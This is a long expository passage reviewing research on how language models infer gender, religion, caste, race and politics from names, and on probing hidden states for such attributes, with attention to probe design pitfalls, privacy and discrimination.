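The name Andrea is usually male in Italy and female in Germany. Chinese names pose a further problem when written in Pinyin, the standard Latin-alphabet spelling, because many names with different characters are then spelled the same. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, tested 10,000 Pinyin given names, deliberately including many that both sexes use. Specifying that the names were Chinese raised the commercial tool Genderize.io's agreement with each name's majority gender from 70.4% to 73.7%, but reduced the share of names it classified from 79% to 50%.

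Some of these names contain almost no information about gender. For names where the more common sex made up 50% to 60% of bearers, always choosing that sex would be right for 55.5% of people, and no classifier using only the name could do better. The tools and language models were 51% to 52% accurate on the names they labelled.

Names can also reveal religion or caste where local naming customs reflect them. Dasanaike found that Gemini 3.0 Flash correctly classified 66.5% of Lebanese voters among seven religious sects. It identified 97.2% of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 34.2% of Greek Catholics, whose names resemble those of other sects. In India, it was 75.3% accurate on four caste categories in land records from Bihar, where names often carry caste markers, and 57.7% accurate for village council heads in Rajasthan, whose names often lack them. A single accuracy figure for "religion"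 or "ethnicity" is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a particular group.

### Gender in the hidden state

While all these experiments measured models' answers, *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) measured gender in the internal representations of four open models with about 4 to 8 billion weights.

They started with nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he". They recorded the models' numbers for each word in thousands of Wikipedia sentences, averaged them, and compared the two words in each pair. A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, then found the direction along which the pairs differed most. This gender direction, *g*, is a list of numbers as long as a hidden state. To score a name, the researchers multiplied each number in its averaged hidden state, *n*, by the matching number in *g*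 and added up the results:

gender score = *n*₁*g*₁ + *n*₂*g*₂ + … + *n*ₖ*g*ₖ

An and colleagues gave 470 first names a gender score, with higher scores meaning a more feminine representation. They put each name into the same set of Wikipedia sentences, so differences between scores came from the names. The scores correlated strongly with the share of each name's bearers who are female in US Social Security records. As a check, they trained classifiers to sort the names into mostly female and mostly male. Depending on the model and the type of classifier, the classifiers were right for 65% to 81% of names using only the gender score, and for 62% to 77% using the whole hidden state.

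They then tested whether an occupation changes the score. Their prompt stated that a named person had a certain job, then asked whether that person was male or female, so the name appeared once before the job and once after it. Jobs that mostly women hold, such as nursing, made the second mention's score more feminine than jobs that mostly men hold did. The models' answers shifted the same way. Names that both sexes use shifted most, while strongly masculine or feminine names shifted less in three of the four models.

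Bayes' rule predicts this, since an occupation is additional evidence and matters most when the name leaves gender unclear. "Samira Valdenholt designs bridges" might make the model's representation of her slightly more masculine when she is mentioned later, but her first name would probably outweigh her job.

The second mention also came before the words "male or female", so the hidden state there contained gender information before the prompt asked about it. But first names reveal gender more readily than any other attribute, and the researchers said they could not find enough data to use first names in the same way for religion, age or nationality.

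### What averaging over a text does

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, found a weaker result for names. They collected requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles. One used features more common in women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we". The other was more direct. They then added an instruction to sign off with a common man's or woman's name, and trained probes on the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B.

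Probes for the writing style reached an accuracy of 0.988, where 0.5 is chance. Probes for the gender of the sign-off name peaked at 0.717. Van Koevering and Field conclude that the model encodes the name's gender much more weakly, but their method favours style. They averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in a prompt before training the probes:

*h̄* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₜ) / *t*

If a prompt has 50 tokens and the name comes last, the first 49 hidden states contain no information about the name. Averaging all 50 shrinks any difference a woman's name makes to the last hidden state to a fiftieth of its size. A probe can scale a small difference back up, but the topic and wording of the other 49 tokens also vary from prompt to prompt, and this variation can hide the difference. Averaging weakens the effect of style much less because words like "maybe" and "we" appear throughout the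 text and affect the hidden states of later tokens.

The figure of 0.717 therefore measures how well a probe can read gender after averaging. Accuracy might be much higher at the last name token. On the other hand, the same common names recurred across prompts, so a probe could have scored above chance partly by learning to recognise those names. Testing a probe at the last name token, on names it had not seen in training, would address both problems.

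### Whom the models leave unclassified

Models do not always answer when asked to classify a name. Pipal and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small Qwen model to classify North Carolina voters by race, using their full names and the country code "US". Haiku labelled only half of the voters, explicitly refusing for 21% and answering "Unknown" for 29%. It was right for 89.3% of those it labelled. Gemini labelled 90.7% of the voters and was right for 78.6% of those.

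| Voter's stated group | Haiku: labelled | Haiku: correct when labelled | Gemini: labelled | Gemini: correct when labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 32.5% | 93.9% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| Black | 25.0% | 67.2% | 82.6% | 53.8% |
| Hispanic | 81.8% | 94.4% | 97.8% | 87.0% |
| Asian | 70.6% | 88.9% | 94.0% | 80.6% |

Both models did worst on Black voters, whose surnames overlap heavily with those of White voters. Haiku correctly identified only 16.8% of all Black voters in the sample, while pyethnicity, an older type of classifier trained on voter files, correctly identified 90.0%. Haiku's high overall accuracy came largely from labelling easy names.

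Haiku also refused more often when Pipal and colleagues added the voter's county to the prompt. In a smaller test, the share of voters it labelled fell from 53.8% to 31.1%, perhaps because the prompt looked more like a question about an identifiable person. Haiku left 75% of Black voters unlabelled but only 18% of Hispanic voters, so a missing label was itself evidence about race. Adding Haiku's answers and non-answers to BISG made the combined guesses more accurate.

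Missing and wrong labels distort any research that relies on them. In the sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of White voters were registered Democrats, a gap of about 53 percentage points. The gap measured with Haiku's labels was only about 34 points, because each labelled group included people from the other. Labels from every other tool tested understated the gap by more.

For age, the error went the other way. White voters were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but Haiku's labels implied a gap of about 10 years. Most of this error arose because the Black voters Haiku labelled were unusually young. Those for whom it answered "Unknown" had an average age of 55, compared with 50 for all Black voters. Pipal and colleagues suggest that distinctive first names may be more common among younger people, though their data cannot confirm this. An analyst who discarded the unlabelled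 voters would have overestimated the age gap between the two populations because of this pattern in names.

### Privacy, discrimination or both?

If a model guesses that every Samira is Muslim, it may not be invading any one Samira's privacy. It has disclosed no record about her, and anyone who knows her name and the local naming customs could make the same guess. On this view, the problem is discrimination. The guess does harm when it leads someone to treat Samiras worse than Emilys, whether or not a particular Samira is Muslim.

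One argument for treating these guesses as a privacy matter is that they help people find members of a minority. Someone with a list of names and a cheap model can produce a shorter list that is mostly right, even without certainty about each person. For Armenian Orthodox voters in Lebanon, whom Gemini identified 97% of the time, the guess is nearly as revealing as an official record. Human readers could always do this for a few names in a culture they knew, but a model can do it for millions of names from many cultures. People who choose not to disclose their religion can still hardly avoid giving their names.

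A guess about someone's religion that is right 5% of the time reveals almost nothing, but an employer who acts on it may still discriminate. As the posterior approaches 100%, the guess increasingly discloses a fact as well. An and colleagues warn that wrong guesses can also cause disrespect, when the gender a model associates with a name differs from the gender the person identifies with.

The guesses also have defensible uses. Researchers infer race from names to detect unequal treatment where nobody recorded race, and a ban on all such inference would make some discrimination harder to prove. But statistics about groups don't require publishing a label for each person. In Pipal and colleagues' study, the method that came closest to the true gap in party registration used probabilities instead of assigning each voter a race.

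A name-based guess can raise both concerns, and the privacy concern grows as the guess becomes more accurate and applies to fewer people. A guess that is the same for everyone called Samira seems impersonal, because thousands of women have that name. But a model usually receives a full name, which supports better guesses than a surname alone, and there may be only one Samira Valdenholt, in which case a guess about everyone with that name is a guess about her.

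## Reading attributes out of hidden states with probes

Language models guess personal attributes well from names when asked, but their answers don't reveal whether the hidden state at the name already contained the guess, or whether that state holds anything about the particular person. Researchers investigate both questions with probes, which are easy to fit, though it can be hard to work out why a probe succeeded.

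### Fitting and testing a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model encodes people's religion. She collects the names of a few thousand people whose religion is publicly known, such as politicians and athletes who have talked about it. She puts each name at the start of the same short prompt, so that the hidden state at the name cannot depend on a question about religion. She then runs the prompts and records each layer's hidden state at the last token of the name. For Mistral-7B, this gives 32 lists of 4,096 numbers per person.

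Next she sets some of the people aside, perhaps a fifth, and fits a logistic regression to the rest, separately at each layer. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* uses the same kind of probe for a different purpose, to test whether models distinguish appropriate from inappropriate disclosures of information. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) gives this formula:

P(*y* = 1 | *h*ₗ) = σ(*w*ₗ · *h̃*ₗ + *b*ₗ)

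In the religion example, *y* = 1 means that the person is Muslim. The vector *h̃*ₗ is the hidden state at layer *l* after rescaling, which subtracts each number's average and divides by its standard deviation. Like KEEN, the probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers, using the learned weights *w*ₗ, and adds a learned constant, *b*ₗ. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns the total into a probability. Totals of −2, 0 and 2 become probabilities of 12%, 50% and 88%.

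Researchers fit the probe by finding the weights that give the correct labels the highest probability. With 4,096 weights and only a few thousand people, a probe can fit its training examples almost perfectly by relying on coincidences. Researchers therefore usually add a penalty for large weights, known as regularisation, and judge the probe only on the people they set aside. They should also use a third group of people to choose the best layer, because the highest of 32 layers' scores on the test group tends to be inflated by luck.

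### Succeeding without knowledge of the person

A high score on unseen people can still have several dull explanations. The simplest is class imbalance. If 5% of the people in the sample are Muslim, a probe that always answers "not Muslim" is right 95% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving both groups equal importance:

balanced accuracy = (share of Muslims classified correctly + share of others classified correctly) / 2

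A probe that labels everyone "not Muslim" gets 0% of the Muslims and 100% of the others right, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Researchers can also make the groups equal in size, as *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) did by randomly discarding members of the larger group when probing Gemma and Llama models for attributes of chatbot users.

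Balanced accuracy is the right measure of whether the hidden state contains the information, but it overstates how well the probe would work on a real population. Suppose a probe classifies 90% of Muslims and 90% of non-Muslims correctly. In a group of 1,000 people of whom 50 are Muslim, it would correctly label 45 of the Muslims but also label 95 of the other 950 people as Muslim, so about two thirds of the people it labels as Muslim would not be.

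Name cues are harder to exclude. *It's All in the Name* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2020) trained classifiers to infer religion in South Asia from the letters of people's names, and they were highly accurate even on names outside the training data. Testing a probe on unseen people therefore does not remove the cue, because an unseen Samira has the same first name as the Samiras in the training set. One remedy is to compare the probe with a classifier given only the spelling of the name.

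Researchers can also run the probe on invented names. The model has no facts about an invented person, so any religion the probe finds must come from the name. *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022) shows how strong this cue can be. The researchers made up names typical of each religion, such as Ayman Elamin, and had GPT-3 continue sentences beginning "X walked into a". From the continuations, a classifier could identify the religion associated with each name with F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.85. F1 combines the share of a group's members that a classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that group, and a perfect score is 1. The scores were almost as high as when the prompt stated the religion. This experiment examined GPT-3's text rather than its hidden states, but a probe could pick up the same cue.

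The model may also encode other facts about the person. If it has learned that a footballer comes from Egypt, a probe for religion can do well by detecting the country. Even loosely related facts can improve classification. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, raised the accuracy of ethnic classification from 84.7% to 86.7% by including details such as party registration in the prompt.

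Hu and colleagues found such a mixture in probes they trained on clinical notes. Some notes did not state a patient's race but mentioned a language or a country of origin. For Asian patients, the words that Llama-3.1-8B associated with these indirect mentions included a country ("Cambodia"), a surname ("wang") and a religion ("Buddhism").

Researchers can control for correlated facts by holding out whole groups. For example, they could train the probe on people from every country except Egypt, then test whether it distinguishes Egyptian Muslims from Egyptian Christians. A probe that had only learned which countries are mostly Muslim would predict the same religion for both groups. Researchers can hold out occupations, surnames or birth decades in the same way.

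### Control tasks and what they miss

The remaining explanation is that the probe itself did the learning. A sufficiently flexible classifier can memorise which hidden states go with which labels, even if the labels mean nothing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and with probes that identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random, and the word kept that label wherever it appeared. A probe could succeed at this only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They called the difference between the two scores selectivity:

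selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large neural network were equally good at identifying parts of speech, but the network was also very good at memorising nonsense labels. Its high score on the real task was therefore weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes. This is one reason researchers generally prefer linear probes such as logistic regression.

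*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language, because its ideal solution is a pure memoriser that guesses the most common label for any word it hasn't seen. Low selectivity shows that a probe can memorise, but doesn't prove that it relied on memorisation in the real task.

For research on people, a bigger problem is that the usual control task can't detect name cues. Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe can beat chance on the control task only for words that occurred in its training data. If a researcher gives each person a random label and then tests the probe on people it hasn't seen, it will score at chance because it can't have memorised their labels. The probe's selectivity will then look excellent even if it relies only on first names. Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the model encodes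 the target property, but in this case the model may encode only the person's first name.

A control from a different field of research fits the problem better. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success or failure from hidden states at different positions in a model's reasoning. Success was more common at some positions than others, so a probe could do well by detecting the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among hidden states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but removed the link between individual states and outcomes.

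A probe's AUROC is the probability that it ranks a random success above a random failure. On average, the real probes' AUROC was about 0.28 higher than the shuffled probes' for a LLaMA model and 0.26 higher for a Qwen model, so the real probes must have detected more than position.

The same control would work for names. The researcher shuffles the religion labels among people who share a first name. If 84% of the Samiras in a dataset are Muslim, 84% of them still have the label "Muslim" after the shuffle, but which ones is random. A probe that uses only first names will do about as well with the shuffled labels as with the real ones, while a probe that detects something about individual Samiras will do better with the real ones.

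### Authors, users, groups and personas

Most published probes for sensitive attributes do not test named individuals. *SocioProbe* (Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022), one of the first systematic studies, looked for attributes of the people who wrote the texts a model processes. The researchers gave RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two model families that preceded today's chatbots, product reviews and social media posts by writers of known gender and, in some cases, known age. They averaged the hidden states over each text and trained a small neural network to predict the writer's gender or age from the average.

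The results depended on the kind of text. With the large version of RoBERTa, the probe identified the gender of public figures from their Facebook posts with an F1 score of 81%. For members of the US Congress, whose posts are more formal, the score was only 57%. Lauscher and colleagues also compared models trained on between 1 million and 30 billion words. Probes did better on models trained on more text, and the improvement had not levelled off at 30 billion words.

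Because a neural network can memorise, Lauscher and colleagues checked their results with a second method, minimum description length. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) had proposed it as an alternative to control tasks. In the version they used, the researcher trains the probe on a tiny part of the data, measures its errors on the next part, adds that part to the training data and repeats. The total error is low if the probe learns the attribute from few examples, which suggests that the hidden states encode it clearly. Both methods showed the same trends. The results show that the models encoded differences in how men and women, or younger and older people, write in these settings, but they are not evidence about names.

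*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* trained probes on models' hidden states for chatbot conversations to predict users' attributes, including ethnicity, religion, political stance and employment. In some of the later layers, the probes did better on nearly all the datasets than both random guessing and always choosing the most common answer. Their predictions were based on what the users had talked about.

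Two other studies used sentences about demographic groups. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compared 340 pairs of sentences for each of gender, race, religion and age. The sentences in a pair differed only in the group they mentioned, such as a "Christian neighbor" or a "Muslim neighbor" with the same profession. Hu and colleagues' probes, trained on toxic statements about Asian, Black, Latino and Native American people, identified the group about 75% of the time. A probe that finds religion or ethnicity in such sentences may only be detecting a word the model has just processed.

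In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) had Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, write 270 introductions to research articles, half in the persona of a British academic and half in that of a Chinese one. They averaged the hidden states over each introduction and trained a logistic regression at each of 35 layers to predict the persona's nationality.

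At layer 18, the probe was 96.8% accurate in cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set. It also correctly classified all 54 texts in a separate test set. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to 49.9%. Jackson and colleagues also trained probes on one family of prompts and tested them on another, and accuracy ranged from 58.9% to 93.3%. A classifier that saw only the words of the finished texts was right 37% of the time in cross-validation. The researchers found no significant differences in grammar or tone between the British and Chinese texts as a whole.

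They conclude that the model encodes nationality in a way that readers of the text cannot see. But every prompt stated the nationality, and attention could carry that information to each word the model wrote, so the probe may have detected little more than the instruction. The comparison with the text is also weak evidence, because the text classifier was right only 37% of the time, while random guessing would be right half the time. Each prompt template appeared equally often with both nationalities, so when one British text was held out, most of the remaining texts from its template were Chinese, and a classifier that relied on the template would tend to give the wrong answer.

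### Politicians and their politics

*Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) comes closest to directly probing for a sensitive attribute of named people, in this case their politics. The study used 552 American politicians, made up of the president and everyone who served in Congress between 2019 and 2021. Political scientists have scored each of them from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), based on how they voted. The prompt asked the model to generate a statement by the named person, described as "a politician in the United States", and did not mention a party.

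Kim and colleagues tested three models with about 7 billion weights. They fitted a separate linear probe to the output of each attention head (Llama-2-7b-chat has 1,024). They trained the probes on half the politicians and tested them on the other half. For the best head in each model, the correlation between the predicted and actual order of the politicians was 0.85 to 0.86. It was about 0.15 when they reassigned the politicians' scores at random. More flexible probes did hardly any better.

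A probe could achieve nearly the same result by recovering only each politician's party. The two American parties are similar in size in Congress and barely overlap on this scale. If they were equal in size and did not overlap, a predictor that used only party would have a rank correlation of √3/2, or about 0.87, with the true order. Even the average of the 32 best heads reached only 0.86 to 0.89. Showing that the models encode more than party would require measuring the correlation within each party. Nourji (2026) has extended the approach to the European Parliament, whose members belong to many party groups, so a two-way split should explain less there.

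Party membership is sensitive information under Article 9, so the result still matters for privacy. Name cues probably can't explain it, because many politicians with similar names belong to opposing parties. The probes must have relied largely on what the models had learned about these people, or at least about people with those exact names. The same probes also predicted the political slant of 400 news outlets, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80, so they were not simply reading off memorised scores.

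But politicians appear in training data largely because of their politics. The prompt also asked the model to write in the person's voice, which makes their opinions relevant. And the probes used the model's response to the whole prompt rather than the hidden state at the last token of the name. The study therefore doesn't show that a model encodes a bridge engineer's politics when asked to summarize her career.

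There appears to be no comparable published probe for the religion, ethnicity, health or sexual orientation of named individuals. One obstacle is that researchers would need a list of real people labelled by religion or illness, and such a list is itself sensitive.

### What the words in a name already reveal

Dates of birth and death are easier to study because encyclopedias record them. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used them to test how much a language model adds to what the words in a name already reveal. Earlier researchers had found that probes on Llama-2's hidden states could predict when historical figures died, and had taken this as evidence that the model contains something like a timeline. Barenholtz repeated the analysis on the same list of 37,539 people, presenting each name on its own and using the hidden state at its last token.

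For comparison, Barenholtz used static word vectors. These give each word a fixed list of numbers, computed from the other words that tend to appear near it. He represented a name by averaging the vectors of its words, without running a language model. He also used entity vectors, which are static too, but each belongs to a particular Wikipedia article rather than a word, so two people with the same name have different entity vectors.

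He measured the probes' success with *R*², the share of the variation in the years of death that the predictions explain:

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

Here *y* is a person's actual year of death, *ŷ* is the predicted year and *ȳ* is the average year. Perfect predictions give 1, always predicting the average gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative number. The table shows results for the 4,707 people in the test set who had an entity vector:

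| What the probe sees | *R*² | Median error in years |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.54 | 175 |
| Average of word vectors (Wikipedia2Vec) | 0.65 | 150 |
| Entity vector (Wikipedia2Vec) | 0.80 | 109 |
| Hidden state of Pythia-2.8B | 0.74 | 124 |
| Hidden state of Llama-2-7B | 0.82 | 84 |

The words in a name thus provide much of the information needed to date its bearer, and a fixed vector for the right person does about as well as Llama-2. Barenholtz also found that the probes mostly sorted people into broad periods. Within a century, none of them could usefully put people in chronological order, with correlations of 0.12 or less in the full test set. When he removed the part of the hidden states that a linear formula could predict from the century, *R*² fell to zero, although that part made up less than 4% of their variation.

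This is partly because the dates span nearly 2,800 years, so the century alone explains almost all the variation. The failure within centuries is more informative. Half of Llama-2's predictions were wrong by more than 84 years, so its *R*² of 0.82 doesn't indicate detailed knowledge of individuals.

Accuracy fell further when whole groups were held out of training. Barenholtz divided the people into five periods by year of death, trained the probes on four and tested them on the fifth. Over all five periods, Llama-2's *R*² was 0.19, compared with 0.78 when he split the people at random. Pythia's was 0.11, and the averaged word vectors did worse than always predicting the average year. When he tested the locations of places by holding out one continent at a time, every probe did worse than always predicting the average location. Holding out a whole group is a severe test. For example, a probe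 trained only on people who died in 1151 or later must predict dates outside its training range when tested on earlier deaths. Llama-2's median error was 509 years for the earliest period but only 97 to 133 years for the three in the middle. A probe for religion would not have to predict a value missing from its training data, but it could still fail on people from a country that was missing.

Barenholtz argues that decoding a property from a language model cannot show that it represents the world internally, because associations between words would produce the same result. This distinction matters little for privacy, since an association between a person and a religion can harm that person whether or not it belongs to a coherent picture of the world. A more relevant comparison is between Wikipedia2Vec's word vectors and its entity vectors, which come from the same text. Using entity vectors,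 which identify the right person, raised *R*² from 0.65 to 0.80. Llama-2 scored slightly higher than that when given only the name, which suggests that its hidden states contain information about these people beyond what the words in their names convey.

The separation is incomplete, however, because the vector for a rare surname such as Beethoven mostly represents one person. The people in the table are also relatively famous. For those without an entity vector, Llama-2's *R*² was 0.68.

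### An accurate probe that finds the wrong direction

A probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. Moving a hidden state along that direction raises the probe's prediction but may not change the model's own output. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows this using the birth years of named people in Llama-2-7B.

In one experiment, researchers took 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999 and gave the model prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19", which it completes with the next digit. They probed the hidden state at the last name token at layer 8. The name comes first, so that hidden state could not depend on the words about birth. Age is a protected characteristic in British law, so this is one of the few experiments that test for a protected attribute of named people before the prompt mentions it. The experiment did not separate facts about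 the person from the age that a first name suggests.

Emneby and colleagues used linear regression because a birth year is a number. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that minimise the squared error on the training data. Ridge regression also penalises large weights, with a strength λ that the researcher sets. The researchers rescaled the birth years so that always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. On the data used for fitting, ordinary least squares looked much better, with an error of 0.07 compared with 0.25 for the ridge probe.

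They then tested whether each probe's direction mattered to the model. They took a person born in the 1920s, say, and another born in the 1980s. They replaced the part of the first person's hidden state that lay along the probe's direction with the corresponding part of the second's:

*h*′ = *h*₁ + (*v* · *h*₂ − *v* · *h*₁) *v*

Here *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the two hidden states and *v* is the direction, scaled to length 1. If the model uses this direction for birth years, its prediction should move from the 1920s towards the 1980s. With the least-squares direction, the predictions were as far from the second person's decade as without any intervention, with a squared error of 13.7. The ridge direction reduced the error to 7.1, and a direction the researchers trained specifically to change the output reduced it to 6.4.

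The explanation lies in how the two methods assign weights. One can describe the hidden states by 4,096 uncorrelated directions, some in which they vary a lot from person to person and others in which they barely vary. The probe's weight on each is

*w* = *c* / (*s*² + λ/*n*)

where *c* is the covariance between the hidden states' position along that direction and the birth year, *s*² is the variance along the direction and *n* is the number of people. For ordinary least squares, λ is zero.

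Suppose a direction has nothing to do with birth years. In a sample of *n* people, its covariance with birth year will still not be exactly zero. By chance, it will typically be about *s*/√*n* when birth years have a standard deviation of 1. The least-squares weight is then about 1/(*s*√*n*), which becomes very large when *s* is small. These are the weights for two irrelevant directions, with 8,000 people and the penalty that worked best in the experiment, λ = 10,000:

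| Spread along the direction (*s*) | Least-squares weight | Ridge weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 0.0001 |

Least squares gives the direction with hardly any variation about a thousand times more weight than the other, purely by chance. The ridge penalty prevents this. In Llama-2-7B, 3,976 of the 4,096 directions had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero, so the unpenalised probe could fit a lot of noise. Its overall direction was 85° from the one trained to change the output, compared with 26° for the ridge probe.

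Testing on unseen people would have revealed some of the problem. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the data, the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.28. The least-squares probe's error on unseen people was still far lower than the error from guessing the average year, yet changing the hidden state along the probe's direction had almost no effect on the model's answer. In a second experiment, with a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, the unpenalised probe was more accurate than the ridge probe even on held-out data, but changing the hidden state along its direction still had almost no effect.

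Someone who wants to expose a person's age needs only a probe that predicts it well. The probe's direction matters to researchers who want to remove the attribute or learn whether the model uses it. If they edit the model along a badly chosen direction and see no effect, they may wrongly conclude that the model ignores the attribute. Here the ridge probe found a usable direction at the same layer where least squares had failed.

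The study covers one language model, and even the best direction left nearly half of the error in place. Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty by checking which value changed the output most accurately, so regularisation alone does not guarantee a good direction. Their mathematics applies to linear regression, but most probes for attributes such as religion use logistic regression.

### A study that would tie an attribute to a person

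A convincing study would compare people who share the same cues but differ in the attribute. For religion, a researcher could take well-known people who have publicly discussed their religion and pair them by country, occupation, birth decade and the religion their names suggest. One pair might be two Egyptian footballers with similar names, one Muslim and one Christian. The researcher would place each name at the start of several neutral prompts, record the hidden states at the name's last token, and fit regularised logistic regressions to them. She would choose the layer and penalty using people outside the test set, and exclude the test set's names and countries from the training data.

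The main result would be the share of pairs in which the probe gives the Muslim a higher probability of being Muslim than it gives the Christian. A probe that relied only on the name, country or occupation would be right about half the time. With 1,000 pairs, the result would rarely exceed 53% by chance. A classifier based on spelling and a probe on static word vectors should both stay near 50%, and if they don't, the matching has failed.

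The researcher would also need people the model cannot know about. Dasanaike used voters who registered after a model's training data ended, and she could similarly use footballers who became publicly known only after that date. Their names and backgrounds carry the usual cues, but the model has memorised nothing about them. If the probe ranks the established players correctly but the newcomers no better than chance, the difference must come from what the model learned about individuals. If it does equally well on both, it is using a cue she forgot to match.

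Even then, the probe might be detecting a related fact, such as the religious school a player attended. An experiment with invented people would rule this out. A researcher would write several thousand short biographies, choosing each person's name, country, occupation and religion independently at random. She would then train an open model further on the biographies, fit the probe on some of the people and test it on the rest, using prompts that contain only their names. Since religion is unrelated to everything else in the biographies, the probe could beat chance only if the model had associated each individual name with its stated religion.

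For a comparison group, she would assign each person a religion in her own records but leave it out of their biography. The probe should score 50% on these people. She could also vary how often each biography appears in the training data to test whether one or two mentions are enough for someone as obscure as Valdenholt.

The invented biographies would show which attributes a model can learn to encode, and the matched pairs would show whether models have learned to encode them for real people. With the biographies, researchers can also study health and sexual orientation without compiling a list of real people's diagnoses or partners.

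## Whether encoded attributes change what the model does

A probe could pass every test described so far and still show only that someone can read an attribute from the hidden state. To learn whether the model uses the attribute, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. They can edit the attribute inside the model or change the name in the prompt.

### Changing an attribute inside the model

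The main technique is activation patching, which Agarwal used. Researchers copy internal numbers from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another, then let the model finish its computation. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) used pairs of prompts that differed only in an identity word, such as "White" and "Black" or "good" and "bad", to look for the parts of the model where copying numbers from the first run into the second brought back the first prompt's answer.

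Researchers can also copy the numbers partially, or exaggerate them:

*h*′ = *h* + α(*d* − *h*)

Here *h* is the original hidden state, *d* is the hidden state from the other run (the donor), and α is the strength of the patch. With α = 1, *d* replaces *h*, and with α = 5 the hidden state moves five times as far.

Patching at a person's name replaces everything the hidden state holds about them. Suppose a researcher replaces the hidden state at "Valdenholt" with one from a Lutheran engineer's name, and the model then writes a warmer reference. The religion might be the cause, but so might the other engineer's gender or fame. Steering is more specific. The researcher averages the hidden states for many people in each of two groups, subtracts one average from the other, and adds the difference, *v*, to the hidden state:

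*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Both methods show whether later layers can respond to an attribute, but not whether the attribute affects ordinary outputs, because the researcher may push the hidden state much further than real differences between names would. Removing the attribute is a better test of ordinary use. If the model treats two groups differently and the gap shrinks after the edit, the model was relying on something the edit removed. If nothing changes, the model may still use a copy of the attribute in another layer, or the researcher may have edited the wrong direction, as happened with the unpenalised probes for birth years.

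### Attributes that models encode but barely use

Robbani's study of survey answers measured both encoding and use in Mistral-7B. It covered 169 groups, each defined by two attributes, such as Asian and Hindu, or aged 18 to 29 and Democrat. For each pair of groups, Robbani calculated how differently they had answered the Pew surveys, averaged over up to 300 questions. Robbani then measured how far apart the model's representations of the two groups were at 1,089 places inside the model. A high correlation between these two distances means that groups with similar opinions also have similar representations.

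The best matches were in the outputs of single attention heads. To avoid rewarding lucky heads, Robbani chose them on one part of the data and scored them on another. The table compares these corrected correlations with how far the model's predicted answers moved when Robbani replaced the whole identity in the prompt:

| Attributes defining the groups | Correlation between internal and real differences | Movement of answers, as a share of prediction error |
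|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 | 2.6% |
| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 | 1.0% |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 | 1.6% |
| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 | 3.6% |
| Race and political ideology | 0.30–0.41 | 9.2% |
| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 | 1.2% |

The movements in the table average 3.2%. The figure of under 2% came from a different set of questions and counted only movement towards the new group's real answers. In one example, Americans aged 18 to 29 and 50 to 64 differed by 11 percentage points, but swapping the age group moved the model's prediction by only 1.7 points. A version of Mistral trained to follow instructions was hardly more responsive, at 3.9%.

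Robbani then patched all 32 attention heads of one layer at the token that stated the identity. Only one result, for race and political ideology at layer 11, remained significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.002). That patch reproduced 42% of the effect of changing the identity in the prompt. The model's internal map of these groups was among the least accurate, while patching a single head that had one of the best maps never reliably moved the answers in the right direction. An accurate map was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the model to use an attribute.

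The model also left much of the encoded information unused in its answers. A probe on that one head, which outputs only 128 numbers, predicted the groups' survey answers 21% to 31% more accurately than the model's own answers did. But averaging other groups' real answers to the same question was even more accurate, so the probe had mostly recovered what Americans in general think about each question.

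Robbani tested only one task, used labels instead of names, and patched only one model. The answers came from the probabilities of the answer letters, so the experiment does not show how an identity affects longer text. The internal maps also became less accurate in most cases once the prompt contained a survey question.

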